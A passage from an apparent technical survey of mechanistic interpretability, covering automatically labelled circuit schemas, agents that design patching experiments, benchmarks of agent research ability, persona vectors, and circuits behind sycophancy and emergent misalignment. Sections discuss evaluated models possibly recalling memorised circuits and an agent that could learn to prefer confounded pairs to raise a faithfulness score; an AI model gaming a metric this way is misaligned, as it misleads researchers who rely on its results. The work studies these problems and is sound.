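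Haklay and colleagues build the circuit backwards from the output at the last position, because simply taking the highest-scoring connections often leaves pieces that don't join up. At each step they add the connection with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. When the circuit reaches the chosen size, they remove any node with no path from an input token.

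### How a schema makes positions comparable

A schema is an ordered list of labelled spans that together cover the whole prompt. The two prompts about the war and the plague could share this one:

| Span | Prompt about the war | Prompt about the plague |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | The | The |
| Subject | war | Black Plague |
| Duration | lasted from | lasted from |
| Starting century | 14 | 13 |
| Starting year | 53 | 46 |
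| Link | to | to |
| Final century | 14 | 13 |

"War" and "Black Plague" now count as one position. Suppose a connection scores −0.6 at "war", −0.1 at "Black" and −0.7 at "Plague". Its score for the subject span is −0.6 in one prompt and −0.1 + (−0.7) = −0.8 in the other, which gives an average of −0.7. In general,

$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts, $e$ is a connection between spans, $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level connections that it covers in prompt $x$, and $g_x$ is the score of each of those.

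To test the circuit on a prompt, the researchers translate the circuit back into tokens. A crossing connection from a two-token span to a three-token span becomes six connections, so wide spans make a circuit larger. Scores can still cancel within a span, and a schema with a single span for the whole prompt would bring back the original problem.

A schema matches prompts from different pairs, but the clean and corrupted prompts within a pair still need the same number of tokens, as in ordinary attribution patching. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) handles pairs of unequal length with a fixed rule. Both prompts follow a strict format with the same markers, and the rule matches the positions between two markers proportionally. If a segment runs from position 10 to 14 in one prompt and from 10 to 18 in the other, position 12 corresponds to position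 14. The rule needs no generator model, but it matches tokens by position, regardless of meaning.

### From draft schemas to labelled prompts

Someone who knows the task can write a schema by hand, but every data set needs a new one, and each prompt then has to be divided accordingly. Haklay and colleagues gave both jobs to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024:

1. They draw three groups of five prompts from the data set, and the generator drafts a schema for each group.
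2. The generator sees all 15 prompts and the three drafts, and merges the drafts into one schema.
3. The generator applies the merged schema to the 15 prompts. A program checks each result and reports any errors back, and the generator gets up to three attempts per prompt. Unless the schema works on at least 80% of the prompts, the process starts again.
4. The generator applies the schema to every prompt in the data set, one at a time.
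5. The run counts as successful if at least 90% of the prompts end up with valid labels. The others drop out.

A labelling is valid if it contains all the spans and no others, in the right order, and if each token belongs to exactly one span. The program accepts an empty span only after several failed attempts to fill it. These are formal checks, so they can't show whether a label makes sense.

### Showing the generator which tokens matter

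A schema can make grammatical sense and still suit the target model badly. One of Claude's schemas put "Jason and Crystal" into a single span called "Primary Subjects". That is a natural way to divide the sentence, but the model has to tell the two names apart, because one is the subject of the last clause and the other is the answer.

Haklay and colleagues therefore gave the generator a saliency mask, which marks the tokens that most influence the target model's output. For each token, they multiply the vector that represents it at the input by the gradient of the metric, element by element, and take the length of the result:

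$$s(t) = \lVert e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} M \rVert$$

A softmax turns these values into shares that add up to 1, and the mask marks each token whose share is above $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With four tokens and saliencies of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the shares are about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. Only the first token's share exceeds 25%, so the mask leaves out the second token, although it has some influence.

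The generator is instructed to give a marked token its own span only if the same role is marked in many prompts, because single masks are noisy. In five indirect-object prompts that Haklay and colleagues print, the masks mark all three names every time, but also "and" twice and a comma twice. From these prompts, Claude wrote a schema with separate spans for the two people.

Two other ways of measuring importance led to similar schemas but required counterfactual prompts, whereas the saliency mask needs only the clean prompts.

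### Results on three tasks

Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. They studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and the greater-than task only in GPT-2 small. Llama-3-8B scored 0% on greater-than because its tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, while the prompts end after the year's first two digits.

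The third task, for Llama-3-8B only, came from Winobias, which tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to interpret pronouns. In one prompt, a doctor offers a nurse some apples "because she had too many of them", and the prompt ends with "The pronoun she refers to the". The right answer is "doctor", but on prompts of this kind the model gave the stereotyped answer 64.8% of the time. The researchers kept only those cases, to find the components behind the bias. They replaced activations with averages over 16 prompts that covered both pronouns, with and without the stereotype. They did not use corrupted prompts for this task because each possible corruption would have isolated a different part of the mechanism.

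The table gives the share of prompts with valid labels and the share of spans that a person using the same schema labelled the same way.

| Task and target model | Valid, no mask | Valid, with mask | Matches a person, no mask | Matches a person, with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | 92.4% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| Indirect objects, Llama-3-8B | 99.9% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
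| Greater-than, GPT-2 small | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Winobias, Llama-3-8B | 98.5% | 96.5% | 89.0% | 98.6% |

These figures come from selected runs with high validity. The researchers ran the pipeline three times for each setting, and 14 of the 42 runs fell below the 90% validity threshold, the lowest at 48.1%. Three runs were still enough to get at least one that met the threshold in every setting.

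The main measure was hard faithfulness, the share of prompts on which the circuit's top prediction matches the full model's. Circuits that distinguish positions reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that don't, and on the greater-than task they needed orders of magnitude fewer connections. Part of this advantage comes from how connections are counted, because a circuit that ignores positions has to include a connection at all 12 positions of a 12-token prompt even if it matters at only one.

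With the mask, Claude's schemas gave circuits about as faithful as those from human-designed schemas. In Llama-3-8B they did slightly better on indirect objects in the main run, but all three runs together showed no clear difference between human schemas and Claude's, with or without the mask. On Winobias the mask helped consistently, though the human schemas generally had the best top-prediction scores across runs. Unexpectedly, the smallest Winobias circuits often gave the correct answer, although the full model gave the stereotyped one on every prompt. The stereotyped answer became dominant only as the circuits grew.

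The mask's effect is clearest in the Greater-than task. Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span without the mask, but separated the first two digits from the last two with it, as the human schema does. Only the last two digits differ between the clean and corrupted prompts, and a token can't influence the tokens before it, so connections at the first two digits must score zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues confirmed in their copying task that all scores before the first changed token are exactly zero. A single span for the whole year therefore adds a useless copy of each connection at the first two digits. This probably explains why small circuits from the schema written without the mask were less faithful than those from the schema written with it, but not why larger ones were more faithful.

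The greater-than prompts all have the same number of tokens, so only the other two tasks test whether schemas work for prompts of different lengths.

### Wrong labels and changes of order

Labels that are valid but wrong stay in the data, because no program can detect them in general. For instance, a generator could assign "The Black" to the opening and "Plague" to the subject and still pass every check. If a connection scores −1 at one token and the generator puts that token into the neighbouring span in 10% of prompts, the right span gets an average of −0.9 and the neighbour −0.1. Occasional errors like this mostly make positions in the circuit less precise. An error repeated throughout one template could do more harm, because it would look like a real effect at the wrong position.

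The spans must also come in the same order in every prompt. The indirect object is the first name in "Mary and John … John gave" but the second in "John and Mary … John gave", so Haklay and colleagues had to treat these as two data sets with separate schemas. One schema could cover both only if the two names shared a span, which would mix their signals. For GPT-2 small, separate schemas may be better anyway, since Franco and colleagues found that its circuits differ with the order of the names. But the more freely a generator varies its sentences, the more schemas this approach requires, each with fewer prompts.

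Haklay and colleagues also tried Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o as generators, and neither reached the threshold for valid labels. All three generators are from 2024, so these failures are weak evidence about current models, which probably follow the format more reliably. A better generator would not remove the need for a fixed order, and there would still be no agreed standard for a good schema.

### Later ways of labelling positions

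No later study appears to have used the full pipeline. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits are limited because they don't separate positions, and leave position-aware discovery to future work. Haklay's next project, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), starts from circuits that others have found and groups their components separately at each token position.

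*Executable Decision Circuits of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies something close to a schema to models that take both images and text. It assigns every token to one of six roles, such as image, question or the position that produces the answer, and learns which components to keep for each role. The prompt format determines the roles, so no generator model is needed. But the roles are coarse, because all the words of a question share one.

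*Lost in Reordering* (2026) studies why models fail on maths problems when the wording is rearranged. It uses a language model to label the words with categories such as subject, verb, number and unit. These labels don't have to come in a fixed order, which suits prompts whose order changes. Annotators checked the model's labels and corrected them where necessary.

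## Agents that write their own patching pairs

In the studies described so far, people designed the patching experiment, and a language model or a program supplied or labelled the prompts. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026), Haklay and colleagues built an agent that designs the experiments itself. It writes prompts, patches between pairs of them, and uses the results to decide what to write next. CHIVE works in a similar loop, but its agent sees only the target model's responses, not its internals.

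People still supply the task, 20 prompts and the list of components in the circuit. The agent has to explain what each component does. Since others have already established that these components matter, the agent uses patching to find out what information each one carries.

### How the agent works

The agent is Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic, 2025), with a long set of instructions and four tools. The first tool lists the tokens of a prompt with their positions. The second shows how an attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens. The third, the logit lens, treats a component's output as if it were the model's final vector and lists the next words that vector would predict. The fourth patches a component's output from one prompt into another and reports how the next-word probabilities change.

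The agent studies one component at a time, starting from attention patterns and logit-lens results for ten of the prompts. In each round, it analyses the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and requests experiments, stating the purpose of each. Ordinary software runs the experiments. When the agent stops requesting experiments, it submits a short description of the component. Claude then groups the components by function, using only these descriptions and their attached evidence.

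The instructions require the agent to use patching and describe inventing a counterfactual prompt as better than reusing a supplied one. The two prompts can differ in length because the tool takes a separate position for each. This avoids the alignment problem for a single component at a single position, but the agent has to pick the matching positions. The example in the tool's instructions wrongly gives position 10 for "Italy" in "The capital city of France is Paris. The capital city of Italy is". If each word and full stop is one token and counting starts at 0, "Italy" is at position 12, or 13 if a marker opens the text. An agent that made this mistake would patch the wrong word without seeing an error message.

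### What the agent did with one head

Haklay and colleagues print part of the agent's work on head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues had identified this head as one of those that copy the right name to the output in sentences about Mary and John. In three example prompts from the first results, the head gave 0.81 to 0.87 of its attention to the recipient's name. The agent's hypotheses included that the head finds the recipient of a gift, that it finds whoever is not acting, regardless of the verb, and that it tracks the person named first in the sentence.

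It then wrote new prompts to see where the head would attend. Three were meant to test other verbs, and two to test the order of the names.

| Prompt | Verb of giving? | Position of the person who isn't acting |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to | No | Second |
| Emma and David were at home. Emma listened to | No | Second |
| Robert and Lisa entered the room. Robert looked at | No | Second |
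| Jennifer and Stephen went to the station. Stephen gave a necklace to | Yes | First |
| Kenneth and Ryan went to the house. Ryan gave a ring to | Yes | First |

The sentences are natural and each set has a sensible purpose, but the verb and the order change together between the sets. If the head had behaved differently in the two sets, the agent could not have told which change was responsible. Having Jennifer rather than Stephen give the necklace would have separated the two changes.

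The agent also seems to have read one prompt at the wrong position. It requested the attention from position 10 for the first three prompts and from position 13 for the last two. If an opening marker takes position 0 and every word is one token, position 13 is the final "to" in the last two prompts, and position 10 is the last word of the prompts about Emma and Robert but "talked" in the prompt about Sarah. The agent could have checked this with the tool that lists tokens.

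The agent's final description was that the head attends to the person who isn't acting and promotes that person's name, which agrees with the published role. The agent added that the head carries positional information rather than the identity of a name, because patching did not transfer specific names between prompts. This fits badly with the logit lens results, which showed the head strongly promoting a particular name. One possible explanation is that the tool reports probabilities instead of logits. Suppose "Mary" leads a name from the other prompt by 6 logits, and the patch halves that lead to 3. If these are the only two candidates, the other name's probability rises only from 0.2% to 4.7%, which looks like a weak effect.

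### Results on six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on six circuits for which other researchers had already described the components and grouped them by function.

| Task | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect objects | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
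| Completing a three-letter acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Naming the colour of an object | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Naming the object in a box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

They used three measures of agreement:

- Component functionality accuracy: GPT-5 reads the agent's description of a component and picks the closest of the published group descriptions. The measure is the share of components for which it picks the right one.
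- Cluster functionality accuracy: GPT-5 does the same with the agent's description of a whole group. The measure is the share of the group's components that belong to the published group it picked, averaged over the agent's groups.
- Component assignment accuracy: this ignores the descriptions. A program pairs the agent's groups with the published groups so that as many components as possible match, and counts the share that do. If the agent forms the groups {A, B, C} and {D}, and the published ones are {A, B} and {C, D}, three of four components match.

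The agent made 6,382 tool calls, averaging 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Haklay and colleagues analysed every circuit three times and repeated the grouping five times for each analysis. The agent's scores were fairly high, but it seldom reproduced the published account in full.

Some of the agreement is easy to get because the greater-than circuit has only two published groups, one containing all the MLP layers and the other all the heads. GPT-5 could probably pick the right group from a description that only makes clear whether a component moves information or computes with it.

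### Why randomly chosen pairs did about as well

As a baseline, the researchers gave Claude a fixed set of results and asked for a description in one go. They produced the results by running the same tools on ten of the task prompts. For patching, they drew ten counterfactual prompts at random from the task's data set. This one-shot system could not get any more results, yet it did about as well as the agent.

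On these tasks, a model can arrive at roughly the published description without writing its own pairs. But the comparison is weaker evidence about the value of such pairs than it may seem, because the random prompts came from data sets that people had built for the task, so they already had the right form. For a new behaviour, somebody would have to write such a data set before the baseline could run.

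Besides using different pairs from the other system, the agent ran more experiments, chose its own positions and revised its hypotheses, so errors elsewhere could have offset a benefit from better pairs. Both systems also had attention patterns and logit-lens results, which may be enough to identify a head that attends to a name and copies it.

The scoring also misses some of what the agent can do. Haklay and colleagues see its main advantage as testing whether a hypothesis holds on new kinds of prompt, for example with companies instead of people. But a description that includes the result of such a test gets no extra credit if the published description doesn't mention it. Isolating the effect of the pairs would require running the same agent with the same number of experiments and changing only whether the pairs come from the agent, a random draw or a person.

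### Recall, guesses and doubtful labels

Both systems may also have memorized some of the answers during training. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the indirect-object circuit without experiments or web access, it listed 16 of the 18 heads by layer and head number, with their published roles. It also put two wrong heads in one group. The agent's instructions specify which head it is studying, so it could in principle have relied on a memorized role. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit, but with more mistakes.

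This would have been hard to notice from the agent's work. Claude didn't mention recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms. However, one description from the one-shot system called head 9 in layer 9 a "name mover", the term Wang and colleagues coined. Claude's answers were also imperfect, although it could recite most of the circuit when asked.

Other answers are easy to guess. Claude said that it didn't know the circuit for naming the object in a box, but it still gave a plausible outline in which some heads link each object to its box, and later heads find the right box and copy the object. This resembles the published account because such a simple task has few possible solutions.

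To see how far the systems relied on evidence, the researchers mixed the tool results for the indirect-object task with scrambled versions of themselves:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{scrambled}$$

The accuracy of both systems fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so memory alone doesn't explain their performance. Below 0.7 it hardly fell, perhaps because the systems relied on memory or because they could still read the signal. Suppose a head gives "Mary" 0.8 of its attention. At α = 0.5, "Mary" keeps at least 0.4, and the scrambled part adds as much as 0.4 to a random token. If that token differs from prompt to prompt, the pattern is still visible across ten prompts. The test therefore can't measure how much the systems relied on memory at moderate noise.

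The published labels are not always reliable either. Researchers had described head 6 in layer 2 of Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked this on 150 pieces of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They also examined 40 heads that supposedly fetch the right object in the task about boxes. They found that only 12 gave the right object the most attention in more than half of 500 examples, and one head did so in just 2% of them. An agent that describes such a head correctly loses points for disagreeing with the published label.

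### Swapping heads to test the groups

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, replacing the weights of one with those of the other should hardly change the target model's output. They make this replacement separately for the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ) and those that determine what it writes (OV). The distance between two heads is

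$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the predictions for the next token change. The average runs over 40 prompts.

They then score the groups with the silhouette score. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The silhouette score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, averaged over all heads. A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.25$ contributes 0.6 to this average. The average is negative if heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

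| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect objects, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The systems' groups are better than random ones but mostly worse than the published ones. Groups with higher silhouette scores tend to agree more with the published groups, except in Pythia-160M, where there is almost no relation. The greater-than task is missing, and its eight heads all belong to one published group, so there is no division between heads to test.

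The test can help someone choose the best of several runs, but Haklay and colleagues present it only as a proof of concept. It checks only which heads belong together, so a correct group scores just as well with a wrong explanation of its function. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable, even if their functions differ. Heads with the same function in different layers may fail the test because each has adapted to the input at its own layer.

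### HYVE and circuits with known answers

In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) reduced the risk of recall by using circuits that the agent is unlikely to have read about. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, consists of 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to carry out known programs, such as counting or sorting symbols. Each step of a program corresponds to a known component, so the team could derive the right description from the program's code. They left out two indirect-object tasks because a model might remember the circuit for those.

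The benchmark has 163 components, an average of about two per circuit, and each has one of five roles.

| Role | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position separately | MLP layer | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals | MLP layer | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects whether an input has some property | MLP layer | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
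| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

The HYVE agent writes code to observe a component, forms a hypothesis, and plans and runs an intervention to test it. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, the agent tries another hypothesis, up to three per component. It receives the list of roles only at the end, so the list can't shape its hypotheses.

One of the programs computes the share of symbols so far that are "x", so the input c, x, a gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the output of the MLP layer under study differed a lot between "x" and other symbols, but hardly at all among the others. It guessed that the layer detects "x" and tested this by patching the layer's output between "x" and "c" in both directions. The normalised effects were 0.97 and 0.99, which confirmed the guess.

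Contrastive pairs are easy to write in this setting because changing one symbol keeps the length the same and can't alter tone or style. The benchmark therefore tests how well an agent plans experiments and writes code, but not whether it can write clean pairs in ordinary language.

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3-Coder-30B as its underlying model. GPT-5.4 and Gemini also scored all the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower score for each, partly to limit any bias the two models had towards their own descriptions.

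| Result | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| The same, without testing hypotheses | 60% | 65% | 69% | 24% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The figures for roles are less impressive than they look, because calling every MLP layer a mapper and every head an aggregator would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is only slightly higher, and its descriptions were poor.

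The fourth row of the table is more direct evidence for agent-designed interventions than the comparison with the one-shot baseline. Without the testing stage, Gemini's share of correct task descriptions fell by 14 points and Claude's by 10, though the other two models barely changed. But this only compares the agent's interventions with no intervention, so it doesn't show that the agent's choice of intervention was better than a random one.

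An agent can also describe a task correctly without any causal evidence. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same underlying Claude model as HYVE but no fixed procedure. It described the whole task correctly as often as HYVE did, but it intervened on the target model in only 15 cases. In 4 cases, it inferred the task from the example inputs and outputs without ever loading the model.

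Most of HYVE's failures came after it formed a hypothesis. In a sample of 17 components, people judged nearly all hypotheses from the three commercial models to be well supported by the observations. The plans for testing them were weaker. On a scale from 0 to 2, GPT-5.4's plans scored 1.71, Gemini's 1.41, Claude's 1.24 and Qwen's 0.71. In one case, HYVE's hypothesis was that a layer detects spam by combining features of earlier words, but its planned experiment tested only whether the layer mattered for spam. GPT-5.4 wrote the least reliable code, even though its plans scored highest. One recurring bug was miscounting positions because of the opening marker, much like the apparent slip in the prompt about Sarah.

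The ranking changed on Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. The researchers tested the agents on a ten-component circuit for adding three numbers, published after the commercial models' training data ended. Three people rated the agents' descriptions of the components. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had described the most tasks correctly on the benchmark, got only one right and two partly right. It often treated a component as causing the answer because the logit lens showed the answer there, although interventions showed that the component had little effect. Success on small artificial circuits may therefore be a poor predictor of how well an agent will do on a large model.

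### Whether a newer model could choose the task

Both projects start after people have chosen a behaviour and found its circuit. The best models of late 2026 are newer than the ones used in these projects and probably make fewer coding errors. It is harder to say whether they could also choose what to study, because the available evidence comes from other kinds of AI research.

The most favourable result comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), in which models chose experiments for eight machine-learning problems and a separate coding agent ran them. *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem, from a pool of 24 recruited experts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score.

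Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the problem and a fast, reliable score to improve. They note that they did not measure the ability to choose problems, which is part of research taste. When they withheld the scoring function on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', though with so few problems the drop isn't statistically significant. They also noticed habits that would cause trouble in patching. The best human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed, and it bundled several training runs into one experiment where people typically changed one thing.

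The research group Epoch AI reached less favourable conclusions the same autumn. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models averaged 65% on tasks from the group's own work, which included planning research projects. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

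These findings are compatible with TasteVal's, because improving a known score is a different skill from finding a new idea or judging whether a plan is good. The same difference appears in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), where agents completed all the engineering for two unpublished research projects but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closest to studying how models choose a task. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments, which other agents then ran. Model judges rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. The six models also ranked their own proposals before seeing any results. Their top-ranked proposal was the judges' favourite more often than chance would predict, but there was no evidence that it was a better pick than the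 one they had written first.

For circuit analysis, this suggests letting a model propose many behaviours and using code to check whether the target model performs them reliably and whether the tokens line up. Choosing among the behaviours that pass is harder to automate, because circuit analysis has no score as trustworthy as those in TasteVal. A confounded pair can raise even the obvious candidate, faithfulness, as in the grim shop example. An agent that is good at raising faithfulness could therefore come to prefer confounded pairs.

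The models in Kanke's study also tended to propose similar experiments. About 44% of their experiments appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the papers alone. For one paper, all eight runs with the four larger models began with the same check. Agents that choose circuit tasks may likewise stay close to published ones, and for those tasks it is hardest to rule out that the agents are recalling the published answer.

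## Generated pairs for behaviours that span many tokens

Most of the circuits described so far produce a single token, such as a name, a year or a closing bracket. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is spread over many tokens. If a user shares a poem and asks for feedback, a flattering reply and an honest one might both begin "Thank you for sharing this" and differ only in later paragraphs. The logits at the first position are then little help in predicting which reply will follow. Later positions are also hard to compare, because the 40th token of one reply has no counterpart in the other.

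The prompts are also hard to match. Researchers often get both kinds of reply by changing the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. An instruction to flatter rarely has the same length as an instruction to be frank, and the two differ in more than one word.

Researchers can avoid both problems by reducing the behaviour to one token, as Seth and colleagues did when they had a model answer harmful requests with yes or no. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) similarly studies agreement with a user's opinion at the last token. Patching between plain questions and questions with a misleading opinion showed effects in two groups of attention heads, one in earlier layers and one in later layers. Swapping the answer labels instead showed an effect only in the later heads. The early heads therefore seem to carry the opinion, while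 the later ones retrieve the answer. This design separates the two functions well, but it can't show how a model flatters someone over several paragraphs.

### From a description of a trait to a direction

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated pipeline for these behaviours. It needs only a trait's name, such as "evil" or "sycophancy", and a short description. The numbers below come from Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), who reused the pipeline in *Steering at the Source*.

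1. A generator model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts, with one prompt in each pair to bring out the trait and the other to suppress it. It also writes questions that give the trait a chance to appear, and a rubric for scoring it.
2. The target model answers 20 questions under all ten system prompts, which gives 200 responses.
3. The researchers average the target model's activations over all tokens of each response, then subtract the mean for one kind of system prompt from the mean for the other.
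4. They add the resulting vector to the model's activations while it writes, which is called steering, and check whether the trait becomes stronger. A judge model scores answers to 20 new questions from 0 to 100.

The third step computes

$$v = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} h(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

where $T$ contains the responses with the trait, $N$ those without it, and $h(x)$ is the average activation in response $x$ at a chosen layer. Because of the averaging, neither the prompts nor the responses have to line up. This makes the method easy to automate, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied it to 240 traits. That project also filtered the traits by score, keeping those with at least ten pairs that differed by 50 points or more, so instructions that the target model ignored did little harm.

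The pairs are far from minimal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the method to models without chat training, prints one pair for "evil". The evil description of a man named Alex is 54 words long, mentions a chessboard, and says that he speaks with "a quiet malice". The good description is 16 words long and doesn't mention how he speaks. If the other pairs share this pattern, the vector will partly reflect a menacing literary style.

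A persona vector is a direction in activation space that describes how the residual stream at a given layer differs between the two kinds of response. Unlike a circuit, it doesn't identify the heads and MLP layers that write the difference or the later ones that use it. Steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, but two models could produce the same direction with different components.

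### From the direction to three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues then looked for the heads that write the direction. They extracted a separate vector from the output of each attention layer and scored each head by the dot product of its contribution with its layer's vector. A layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so the scores within a layer add up to the squared length of that layer's vector. For example, if the vector is (3, 4) and one head contributes (3, 0), that head scores 9 out of 25.

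Izawa and colleagues tested six traits in Qwen2.5-7B, including evil, sycophancy, humour and a "loser" persona. They used existing prompts for four of the traits and GPT-5 to write the prompts for the other two. Three heads in layer 20 stood out for all six traits. Steering only these heads controlled the trait with less damage to the text's coherence than steering the residual stream.

Surprisingly, evil and humour depend on the same heads. Izawa and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly control style and have little effect on facts. Another possible explanation is that the heads respond to any instruction to play a distinctive character. Every pair contrasts such an instruction with a neutral one, so these heads would score highly for every trait. Pairs that contrast two distinctive characters, such as a humorous one and a gloomy one, would help distinguish between these explanations.

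The three heads are only one stage of a circuit. *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, also from 2026, describes three stages, in which the model gathers clues about the requested character, combines them into a stable signal, and turns that signal into words.

### Scoring a whole response

Patching can deal with long responses if the metric covers all of their tokens. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, start with two prompts and the model's response to each, about 128 tokens long. They patch an attention head from one run into the other and measure how far this moves the model from the original response towards the contrasting one. In place of the logits of two words, they use the log-probabilities of the two responses:

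$$\log P(r \mid p) = \sum_t \log P(r_t \mid p, r_{<t})$$

Here $r_t$ is token $t$ of response $r$ to prompt $p$, and $r_{<t}$ is the tokens before it in the response. Each response gets a single score, so token positions in the two responses don't have to match.

They built 50 prompt pairs for each of three behaviours, and a generator model contributed to only one set:

- Refusal: the researchers wrote pairs of requests by hand that differ in one token, with one request getting help and the other a refusal.
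- Sycophancy: they put haiku from a website into a template that says either "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku" and asks for a critique.
- Verse: GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the system prompt was either "Respond in verse." or "Respond in prose."

They ranked the heads in three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters and steered the highest-ranked ones. A steered response counted as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency. Averaged over many settings, the success rate was 40% for heads chosen by activation patching or attribution patching, 34% for heads chosen by linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), and 27% for random heads.

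The main tests used the same data sets as the search. On new data sets, with 300 samples for each, success ranged from 40 to 80% for refusal and from 20 to 80% for verse, but only from 10 to 30% for sycophancy. The design of the sycophancy pairs may partly explain the low result. A model that praises the haiku its user loves and criticises the one its user hates agrees with the user both times, so the pair isolates the user's sentiment rather than the choice between flattery and honesty. The pair is also a weak test of the ranking of heads, because steering a random 3% of them was enough for complete success on the original data.

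On some models and tasks, steering every head at once worked as well as steering the selected ones. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the selected heads are the ones the model normally uses.

Metrics for whole responses also favour small effects that occur at every token. Suppose a refusal has 100 tokens. Patching head A raises the log-probability of the first token by 5 and changes nothing else, while patching head B makes the style more formal, which raises the log-probability of every token by 0.1. In total, head A adds 5 and head B adds 10, so B ranks higher, although A may determine whether the model refuses at all.

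### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on a narrow kind of harmful advice can make it misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, October 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

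The medical version wrote all the pairs. Each pair is one prompt with an aligned response and a misaligned one. After checking alignment, coherence and meaning, Haseeb and Tahir had 69 prompts. They used 50 to find the heads, 10 for validation and 9 for the final tests.

They replaced the logit difference with three measures:

- To find the heads, they computed a misalignment direction from the 50 pairs in the same way as a persona vector. They then gave the same prompt to the original model and a fine-tuned version, patched one head at a time from the fine-tuned version into the original, and measured how far the activation at the last prompt token moved towards the direction. Both models read the same prompt, so the tokens line up automatically.
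- To compare the fixed responses, they subtracted the average log-probability per token of the aligned response from that of the misaligned one.
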